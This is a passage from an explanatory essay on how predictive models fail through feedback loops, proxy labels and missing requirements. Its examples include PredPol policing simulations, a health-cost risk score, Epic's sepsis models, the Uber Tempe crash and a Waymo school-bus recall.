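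The theorem describes what happens eventually, but not how long it takes. Ignoring chance variation, the number of red balls grows in proportion to the number of black balls raised to the power 10/11. If each area starts with 100 records, B needs about 205,000 before A's share falls to a third. One officer making one patrol a day would take nearly 8,000 years to reach that point. A large force would get there faster, and so would a system that discards old records, but a police department with two such similar areas would probably never reach the end state.

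### Adding crimes that residents report

Most police data also include crimes that residents report, and these arrive wherever the officer happens to be. Let w_d be the weight of discovered crimes and w_r the weight of reported ones, with w_d + w_r = 1, and assume that residents also report crime at the true rate. On an average day, the records for A grow by w_d xλ_A + w_r λ_A, and those for B by w_d(1 − x)λ_B + w_r λ_B. The long-run share is the value of x at which A's share of this growth is also x. When λ_B is larger than λ_A, the solution is

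x\* = ν − √(ν² − w_r λ_A / (w_d(λ_B − λ_A))),

where ν = ½ + w_r(λ_A + λ_B) / (2w_d(λ_B − λ_A)).

With rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, ν is 11 and the fraction under the root is 10, so x\* = 11 − √111, or about 46.4%. If reports carry only 5% of the weight, ν is about 1.053, the fraction is about 0.526, and x\* is about 29%.

| Weight of residents' reports | A's long-run share of patrols |
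|---|---|
| 100% | 47.6% (the true share) |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 20% | 43.0% |
| 5% | 29.0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 0% | 0% |

Ensign and colleagues correctly emphasise that reports reduce the runaway effect without removing it. For areas this similar, though, the remaining error is tiny once reports make up half of the data. The error is larger when the areas differ more. With rates of 10% and 30% and equal weights, A gets about 18% of patrols when it should get 25%.

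So the danger depends heavily on the type of crime, because victims report most of the burglaries that police know about, while officers find much of the drug possession themselves. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate simulation that supports this. The simulation ran a crime-prediction loop under 105 combinations of settings and measured how unequally patrols became distributed across districts. The chance of discovering a crime outside the predicted hotspots explained 69% of the variation in how much the inequality grew, while the chance of discovering one inside them explained about 5%.

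### Correcting for where the patrols went

As a correction, Ensign and colleagues propose that after finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two colours differ. In practice, this means discarding each discovered crime with a probability equal to the chance that a patrol would go to that area.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patrols go to area A and 100 go to area B, with crime rates of 10% and 11%. Officers find 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. If the department keeps 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B, it is left with an average of 9 from A and 9.9 from B, which is the ratio of the true crime rates. It could also keep every record and divide each area's count by the probability of a patrol going there, as the engineers at Bing did with their randomised adverts. Residents' reports don't need this filter because they don't depend on where the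 patrol went.

Ensign and colleagues then tested the correction on PredPol itself, again with simulated crime in Oakland. They trained it on the previous 180 days of incidents and repeated a one-year simulation 300 times. Without the correction, the share of patrols fluctuated wildly from run to run and did not converge on the true share. With it, the share was still noisy but fluctuated around the true value. The correction changes only the input data, so it needs no access to the software's code.

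It does need good records. The department has to log the probability of sending each patrol to each area, where the patrol went, and whether each incident was found by an officer or reported by a resident. Few departments seem to have such records readily available. Reporters asked 38 of them for data on patrols of predicted locations, and only one provided more than a day's worth, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023).

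For the rule to work, patrols also have to be partly random. If a department always sends officers to the boxes with the highest scores, each chosen box has a patrol probability of 1, and the rule discards everything officers find there. Similarly, a lender that uses a strict cut-off cannot reweight its records.

Even a perfect patrol log would not remove errors from the crime reports. The Markup cites a 2012 federal study in which Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely than others to report a crime, while Isaac cites a study covering 1973 to 2005 in which non-white victims were less likely to do so. I don't think anyone can assume the direction of this bias for a particular city. The location on a report can also mislead. Officers in Burbank, California, complained that PredPol sometimes sent them to a nearby police station, apparently after a surge of reports there.

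### A more realistic simulation in Baltimore

Real crime rates change from month to month, unlike those in the urn model. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols, starting in January 2019. It compared PredPol with hot-spot mapping, an older method that smooths past crimes into a density map. One version of the map used the last month of crimes and another used a longer history.

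The simulation had eight settings, one for each combination of 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and records with or without residents' reports. With k officers in a neighbourhood, the chance of detecting a crime there was 1 − 0.5ᵏ, so one officer detected half of the crimes and two detected three quarters. In the settings with residents' reports, each crime had a 40% chance of being reported. Crimes that officers detected or residents reported were added to the data for the next day's forecast.

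Under PredPol, the distribution of officers across neighbourhoods became more unequal in all eight settings, which is consistent with the urn model. The gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in average share of officers widened in four settings and narrowed in the other four. Semsar and colleagues conclude that amplification "is not constant" and can subside for a while before it resumes. The gap narrowed when patrols initially favoured one group of neighbourhoods and then shifted towards the other, so in some cases a longer simulation might have shown it widening again.

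The direction of the drift also depended on which crimes the data included. PredPol moved patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. The Oakland result may therefore not generalise, since that study covered one city and one type of crime.

The older maps had feedback loops too, so a department would not avoid them by replacing PredPol with a simple map of recent crime. PredPol was on average the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police share in five, though its bias usually grew faster.

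The simulation treats the police database as a complete list of crimes, so it cannot detect bias that was already in the records, which was Lum and Isaac's main concern. It also assumes that reporting rates are the same everywhere and that patrols have no effect on crime. No run included every crime in the forecasts' input data throughout, so it is hard to tell how much of the drift came from feedback and how much from ordinary changes in crime over the year. Semsar and colleagues mention a cleaner test of this kind by Chapman and colleagues (2022), which used invented data. When crime was uniformly random, PredPol's forecasts developed hotspots after 48 days with feedback and none without it.

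### The Los Angeles field trial

The best evidence from real patrols comes from PredPol's founders. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyses a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, the algorithm and a human analyst each mapped 20 boxes, 500 feet on a side, where burglary and car crime seemed most likely. Officers received one of the two maps at random, without being told whether the algorithm or the analyst had made it.

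Across whole divisions, the ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day (p = 0.70). Total arrests were similar or slightly lower on the algorithm's days. Inside the boxes the picture was different:

| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst / algorithm | Black share of arrests, analyst / algorithm |
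|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 / 8.5 | 6% / 15% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 / 5.6 | 26% / 26% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 / 10.7 | 70% / 76% |

Arrests in the boxes nearly doubled, but the algorithm's boxes also had far more reported crime, and arrests per crime did not rise significantly anywhere. The differences in ethnic make-up inside the boxes were not significant (p = 0.40), but this is weak evidence that there was no difference, because Foothill's figures rest on two Black people arrested in the analyst's boxes and nine in the algorithm's, and the Black share of arrests rose in two of the three divisions. The trial makes a large shift in arrests across whole divisions unlikely, but does not rule out a moderate one inside the boxes.

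Isaac, who co-wrote the Oakland study, disputes the analysis. He converts the arrests into rates per 100,000 residents of each group and finds a significant increase for Black residents. I don't find this convincing, because he seems to apply a test designed for counts to the rates. Only 3.4% of Foothill's residents are Black, so two and nine arrests become much larger numbers when converted to rates, and look far more precise than they are. He also reports that arrest rates rose after police began using PredPol, especially in areas with a lot of past crime, but he doesn't compare them with rates in divisions that did not use it.

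His point about the kinds of arrest is better. Between 35% and 41% of arrests in the three divisions were for minor "quality of life" offences such as loitering or drug possession. Those arrests could not drive this feedback loop, because the algorithm used reported burglaries and car crimes to forecast more of the same crimes. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that pessimism may be warranted if a department trains the system on arrests or discretionary offences.

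The trial was not designed to detect a feedback loop. The two maps alternated at random within the same division, so crimes recorded under one map could affect later forecasts under both, as in A/B tests of recommender systems. The trial also compared an algorithm with an analyst who also looked at past crime, so both could have sent officers back to the same places.

The daily draw could still have provided a direct test of whether patrols raised later forecasts, much like the test that Wager and colleagues designed for search engines. Some boxes appeared only on the chosen map and others only on the discarded one. Chance alone decided on which days officers received the map with the algorithm's boxes. If forecasts for a box were higher after days when officers had its map than after days when they did not, the patrols must have raised them. Brantingham and colleagues did not report this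 comparison.

It might even have found the opposite, because if patrols deter burglars, victims report fewer burglaries in the patrolled boxes and the forecasts there fall. The trial's earlier analysis found that, for typical patrol times, crime fell by an average of 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analyst's, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. Neither the urn model nor the Baltimore simulation includes deterrence.

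### What happened in deployed systems

Nobody appears to have shown a runaway feedback loop in a deployed crime-prediction system. The simulations show that such a loop is possible and is most likely when officers themselves discover most of the crime in the data. To show one in practice, researchers would need to know which forecasts officers followed, what they found there, and how the next forecasts changed.

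The one department with detailed patrol data, in Plainfield, New Jersey, had almost no feedback loop to study. Police cars visited 129 of 23,760 predicted locations over about ten months of 2018, and officials said that even those visits were coincidental. The Markup checked the other 23,631 predictions and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type during the shift. This success rate of under 0.5% is very poor, but most predictions were bound to fail because the software made about 80 a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes of any type in one day.

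An earlier investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo found that the predictions in 38 cities fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. This doesn't show that the predictions made the imbalance grow. None of the 37 departments other than Plainfield could name an arrest that came directly from a prediction. Officers may have ignored the software in many places, or followed it without anyone recording that they had.

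Milpitas, California, ended its PredPol contract in 2014, and nearby Richmond cancelled later. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the maker of the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but said it had bought none of its crime-prediction code. SoundThinking had already bought HunchLab, a rival forecasting product, in 2018. SoundThinking's patrol software, ResourceRouter, was still on sale in 2025, according to an edgar.tools summary of a company filing.

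## Health algorithms that predicted the wrong quantity, from 2019

A crime-prediction model trained on police records predicts what police will record, which can differ from the crime that occurs. In 2019, researchers found the same kind of gap in software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra help. Unlike most outsiders, they had the deployed system's inputs, training target and scores, along with the patients' later medical records.

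In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use a score to decide who gets in. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

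### A risk score trained on medical bills

The algorithm uses a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs. It does not use race. At the hospital in the study, it automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

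The stated goal was to find people with complex health needs, but the developers trained the model to predict total medical spending in the coming year. Spending was a natural choice because insurers measure it well and sicker people usually cost more.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, using data from 2013 to 2015. At the same score, the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients. These counts can mislead because people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. The researchers therefore also compared blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia, and found that Black patients were in worse health on all five.

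The researchers simulated a programme without this gap to estimate how many Black patients it excluded. They repeatedly replaced a White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure probably overstates what a better model could achieve. The swaps used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which are not known when a model makes its prediction. They also only replaced White patients with Black patients, so a very sick White patient below the threshold was still left out.

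The usual accuracy checks would not have revealed the problem, because the held-out cases were also labeled with spending and the model's spending predictions were well calibrated for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including poor transport, work and childcare demands, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

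Suppose each chronic illness adds $3,000 to a patient's yearly bill, and a Black patient's bill is $1,800 lower than an equally ill White patient's. A White patient with four illnesses then costs $12,000. Black patients who cost $12,000 have an average of 4.6 illnesses, since 4.6 × $3,000 − $1,800 = $12,000. A model that predicts bills perfectly gives all these patients the same score. Making a spending model more accurate therefore does not narrow the gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score.

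### What happened when the label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models in the same way on different labels: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. For each model they examined the 3% of held-out patients with the highest scores. The table gives the share of all costs and illnesses that this group accounted for, and the share of the group that was Black.

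| Label used in training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training on illness nearly doubled the Black share, although it stayed far below the simulated 46.5%.

Doctors' judgement did little to correct the original scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, at the same rate as before, the share would have been 18.3%. If it had enrolled those with the worst predicted health in each band, it would have been 26.9%.

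The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they kept the model's inputs and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The new label was still an experiment when the paper came out. The researchers had begun an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer and hoped to bring the improvements into a future version.

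Cost can still be the right target for some uses, such as forecasting an insurer's bills for the next year. Obermeyer and colleagues consider the manufacturer's choice of cost partly reasonable, because care management is supposed to save money. The rest of the industry also chose cost, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted it.

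But the table weakens this defence for care management. Such programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the model trained on illness captured almost as much avoidable cost as the one trained on total cost. A hospital that cared only about avoidable spending would do best to predict it directly, which would also select more Black patients. The specification should therefore name the use of the score as well as the quantity, because a score suited to budgeting may otherwise be used to decide who gets care.

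### How two versions of a sepsis model defined sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic released a second version in 2022. By August 2025, the new version was in use at 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

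Accounts of the first version's label conflict. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the model's critics describes Epic's definition of sepsis as "based on billing codes alone". A billing code shows that a hospital charged for treating sepsis, but it is a poor guide to the hour it began. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) instead reports that the developers classified cases by lactic acid values, from a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Neither account makes clear what counted as onset.

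The second version uses a clinical definition called Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and a rise of two or more points on a scale of organ failure between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it. An infection counts as suspected if doctors ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics at around the same time.

Researchers time the onset of sepsis differently. Wong and colleagues use the moment when a patient first meets the criteria. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) uses the time of the first culture or antibiotics.

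The two versions also have different inputs. The first used antibiotics as a predictor, but a doctor who prescribes them to treat an infection already suspects one. This is the same problem as with the unplanned blood test described earlier. Wong and colleagues report that the second version addressed earlier concerns about the method, presumably including this one. But Dutta and colleagues list medicines, procedures and laboratory values among its inputs without specifying which medicines. The second version also accepts missing laboratory values without filling them in, so its predictions could still depend on whether somebody ordered a test.

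### Alerts that came after the doctor

In 2021 a University of Michigan team published an outside test of the first version. According to Dutta and colleagues, the model had an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 33% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity), and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its positive predictive value). For every 100 patients with sepsis, it flagged about 275 patients, of whom 33 had sepsis and 242 did not.

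Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The Michigan author who criticised the billing codes thought the two sides differed over what counted as sepsis and when it began. He did not think Epic's own analysis was wrong.

That timing made a large difference at two emergency departments in Houston, where Ostermayer and colleagues examined 145,885 visits in 2023. The first version of the model issued 7,183 alerts. When an alert counted as correct only if sepsis followed within six hours, 550 were correct, a positive predictive value of 7.6%. When sepsis at any time in the stay counted, 2,253 were correct and the value rose to 31.4%. But half of those 2,253 alerts came after the sepsis had begun, so the higher figure includes warnings that arrived too late.

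Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this timing problem in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. The study covered 77,582 patients, with a new prediction every 20 minutes, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*. The first version had an AUC of 0.62 when only predictions from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis were counted. Its AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when only predictions from before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis were counted.

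A separate cut-off at the first blood culture order gave 0.53. According to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the input data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

Epic replied that other organisations had published evidence that the model helped patients. Dutta and colleagues discuss one such study, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the alerts began. They consider the study prone to bias because it used billing codes to identify sepsis patients. If the alerts led staff to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among recorded sepsis patients would fall even if nobody's treatment improved.

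### False alarms in the second version

The second version is better. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits and stays in four health systems where staff were already using the second version, and ran the first version silently on the same patients. Depending on the health system, the AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for the second version and between 0.65 and 0.84 for the first.

To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases. The required score ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a threshold that suits one hospital can be quite wrong for another. Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom the model did not flag, was between 83% and 96%. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis, was only 13% to 26%, because only about 3% of patients had sepsis and even a small error rate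 among the rest produces many false alarms.

These figures count each hospital stay once, but staff receive alerts throughout a stay. They would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured performance both ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they counted by stay, with about six false alerts for each true one, and 0.62 when they counted by prediction, with about 24.

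Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by stay makes the model look more accurate than it is. For a patient with sepsis, their count by stay used the highest score in the eight hours before onset and discarded earlier false alarms. For other patients, it used the highest score of the whole stay, but those stays were usually short, which left less time for a false alarm. The count by prediction is also imperfect because it depends on the chosen time horizon. Tuttle and colleagues also used Epic's general version, while Wong and colleagues tested versions adapted to each site.

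The AUC also leaves out some patients whom the model cannot help. In the first hour of a visit, the second version gives no reliable score until a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and between 10% and 20% at the other sites.

When Wong and colleagues moved the event earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactic acid test, the second version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. This is good evidence that the model often ranks patients correctly before doctors act on their suspicions.

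The evidence from Dutta and colleagues is weaker than it looks. They found no loss of accuracy for Sepsis-3 when they kept only predictions made before the first culture or antibiotics, but they had already used those two events to define Sepsis-3 onset, so this restriction would have removed almost nothing. When they used the first lactic acid order as the cutoff instead, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Their measure of precision also rose, which suggests that this comparison included sicker patients, so the fall in AUC may not be due only to losing the clues in doctors' actions.

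A live alert can also help create the label that later confirms it. If a nurse sees a high score and a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics, the patient has met half of the Sepsis-3 definition. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, but recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced. Two studies that ran the second version silently, by Tuttle and colleagues and by Dutta and colleagues, found AUCs of 0.86 and 0.89, so the inflation is probably small.

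### A wrong kind of label and a wrong set of conditions

The cost label and the Sepsis-3 label have different faults. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls the first proxy bias, where the label and the target are different kinds of thing, such as spending and illness. In target specification bias, the label can be the right kind of thing, but it was recorded under conditions other than those the decision-maker cares about.

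Tal's main example is the pneumonia model mentioned earlier, in which patients with asthma seemed to be at low risk because the hospital gave them intensive care. The model predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86, and there is no reason to think anyone miscounted them. But doctors wanted to know who would be in danger if everyone received the same care.

Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die on an ordinary ward, compared with 10% of other patients. The hospital sends everyone with asthma to intensive care, where 5% of them die. The records give the risk ignoring treatment (5%), but the hospital needs the hypothetical risk on an ordinary ward (20%), in the terms used earlier for readmission.

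Perfect death records would make the 5% more exact, but the 20% would still be unknown. More records from the same hospital wouldn't reveal it either, because they would come from the same policy. Choosing a better label therefore fixes a proxy fault but not this one. The readmission model that ignored nurses' calls had the same fault. The remedy for both is a record of each patient's treatment, along with comparable patients who received different care.

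Fixing the first fault often exposes the second. Replacing spending with chronic conditions gives the care-management model a label of the right kind. But flare-ups depend partly on the care the patient received, and a condition is recorded only if the patient sees a doctor. The programme is also meant to select the patients it would help most. Health systems assume that these are the sickest patients, and a model that predicts illness cannot test that assumption.

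Sepsis-3 is similarly a better label than a billing code, but it applies only if somebody ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised is labelled as not having it. The recorded onset may also come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the median warning before onset ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours, so many correct alerts would have come later than these clinicians wanted to begin treatment. Eight cases are a small sample, and sepsis is easier to spot in a survey than on a busy ward.

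Tal agrees that every label is a proxy in a broad sense, and compares labels to atomic clocks. The definition of the official second assumes a caesium atom free of all outside influence, which no laboratory can provide. Physicists estimate how far each clock departs from that ideal and include the uncertainty in its stated accuracy. By this standard, an imperfect label is acceptable if its users know roughly how it differs from the target and how much the difference matters for their decision. The manufacturer of the care-management algorithm had no such estimate for illness until outside researchers made one.

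### Comparing scores with several measures of the goal

Obermeyer and colleagues' method can be used as a general audit. An organisation first writes down the goal without referring to the columns of its database. It then collects several measures of that goal, such as diagnoses, laboratory results and emergency admissions, preferably with different weaknesses. Finally, it compares people from different groups who have the same score. If only one measure differs between the groups, that measure may be at fault, but if several differ in the same direction, the label is probably wrong.

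In a similar study of sepsis, Dutta and colleagues compared one set of scores from 198,494 hospital visits and stays with three definitions: Sepsis-3; SEP-1, which is used in American hospital quality reports; and ASE, which public health officials use for surveillance.

| Definition | Cases | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| ASE | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The ranking of patients held up fairly well under all three definitions, but the broadest gave more than twice as many cases as the narrowest. If a hospital promises to "detect sepsis" without choosing a definition, it is unclear how many patients it should find.

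This audit is much better at finding proxy faults than target specification bias, because the same treatment can affect several measures from one hospital. In the pneumonia example, deaths and complications might both suggest that asthma is harmless. A record of who went to intensive care would reveal the problem.

### Testing whether a model predicts a forbidden outcome

Sometimes an organisation can identify in advance the wrong quantity that its model might predict. For example, a law school may worry that its admissions model predicts race better than academic success. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test for such cases. The test compares a permissible outcome, such as good grades, with an impermissible one, such as race. "Discriminant validity" is a psychology term for the requirement that a measure doesn't capture something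 it shouldn't.

With one outcome of each kind, the test has four steps:

1. On separate data, convert the model's score into a probability of each outcome.
2. For each person, compute the loss for each outcome. One option is the log loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened.
3. Subtract the permissible outcome's loss from the impermissible outcome's loss.
4. Test whether these differences tend to be above zero, using a signed-rank test, which gives more weight to larger differences.

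Passing the test is evidence that the model predicts the permissible outcome better than the impermissible one, but failing is inconclusive because the model may be faulty or the sample too small. When there are several permissible outcomes, the test ranks all the outcomes by loss for each person and checks whether the impermissible one tends to have the largest loss. Testing several models or outcomes requires a stricter threshold, since repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely.

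Coston applied the test to a model that predicted first-year law school grades from admission test scores and college grades. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which was predicted better than any of the permissible outcomes for 91% of students. A second model, trained to hide race, also failed.

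Even after scores are converted into probabilities, the test is biased toward finding that a model predicts race better than grades, because about 93% of the students in the data were White. If the scores were random numbers, the conversion would give every student a 93% chance of being White, for an average log loss of about 0.25, and a 50% chance of above-median grades, for a loss of 0.69. By this measure, even random numbers predict race better than they predict grades, so the 91% figure is weak evidence. The AUC is more informative because it does not depend on how common an outcome is, and it was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades. The original model probably did track race, but the second model's failure may largely reflect the number of White students.

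For sepsis, the error could be in the opposite direction. If 3% of patients develop sepsis and doctors order cultures for 20%, random numbers would have an average loss of about 0.13 for sepsis and 0.50 for cultures. Comparing these losses would wrongly suggest that the random numbers predict sepsis rather than doctors' suspicions. One remedy is to choose outcomes that are equally common. For example, an auditor of the care-management algorithm could compare how well it predicts the top 3% of patients by spending and the top 3% by illness. Another remedy is to compare the percentage by which the score reduces each loss, relative to a constant prediction.

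Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, on data from Broward County, Florida. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years. The score failed the test for whether a defendant was under 25, and narrowly failed it for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Passing would not have shown that the score predicts crime, because Coston warns that a model can pass by predicting a poor proxy well, and re-arrest depends on where police patrol and whom they stop.

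## Requirements that test scores did not capture, from 2019

A model can have the right target and correct labels and still fail because its specification leaves out a situation it will meet or a behaviour it needs. The best-documented example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software did in the last seconds before the crash.

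### The Tempe crash

The car was doing 44 mph when its radar detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact and about 350 feet ahead. The software classified each object before predicting its path. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane and that unknown objects would stay still. It also used the object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the classification changed.

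| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
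| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was not at a crosswalk and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could use only their speed to predict a crossing, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

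An accuracy score would be a poor guide to this fault, because it counts correct classifications and ignores their order. Suppose two classifiers are each right in five of ten successive readings. One is wrong five times and then right five times, which leaves the software with five readings from which to work out the person's direction, while the other alternates between right and wrong, so the software never has more than one.

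The braking rules also had a gap. When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held off braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms. After that, it was designed to brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision entirely. By then it could not, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit her at 39 mph. Removing the delay alone would not have helped much, because the software also limited how abruptly it could brake. A rough calculation with those limits gives an impact speed of 30 to 35 mph without the delay.

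Harder braking would have made a large difference. The car came with Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated its braking system with 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions and to treat jaywalking as a possible goal. In Uber's simulation, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash.

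People at Uber knew that the test cars would encounter jaywalkers, though the requirement to handle them was missing. Uber's training course for test-car operators included practice with jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers routinely. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone, had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. The agency also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. The company's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan, rarely checked the video of its operators, and had cut the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017. The software's limitations were to be expected in a test vehicle, but they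 made the operator's attention essential, and Uber did little to ensure it.

### Two rules that conflicted

In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The cars stopped or began to stop for the buses, but the software also had features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. If the software determined that a car was in the way, the car moved off again.

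Those features had not caused this behaviour before a software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that release, the software began to classify the car as blocking the bus. The rules for staying stopped and for keeping out of the way were both reasonable, but the design did not reliably give priority to staying stopped. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions, and it installed a correction in November.

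School officials in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo vehicles since the school year began in August, according to Good Morning America, though that count is not limited to this one cause. Waymo's safety chief pointed to the company's overall record of 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Both can be true, because encounters with stopped school buses are a tiny part of all driving and hardly affect the average.

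### Equal scores, different models

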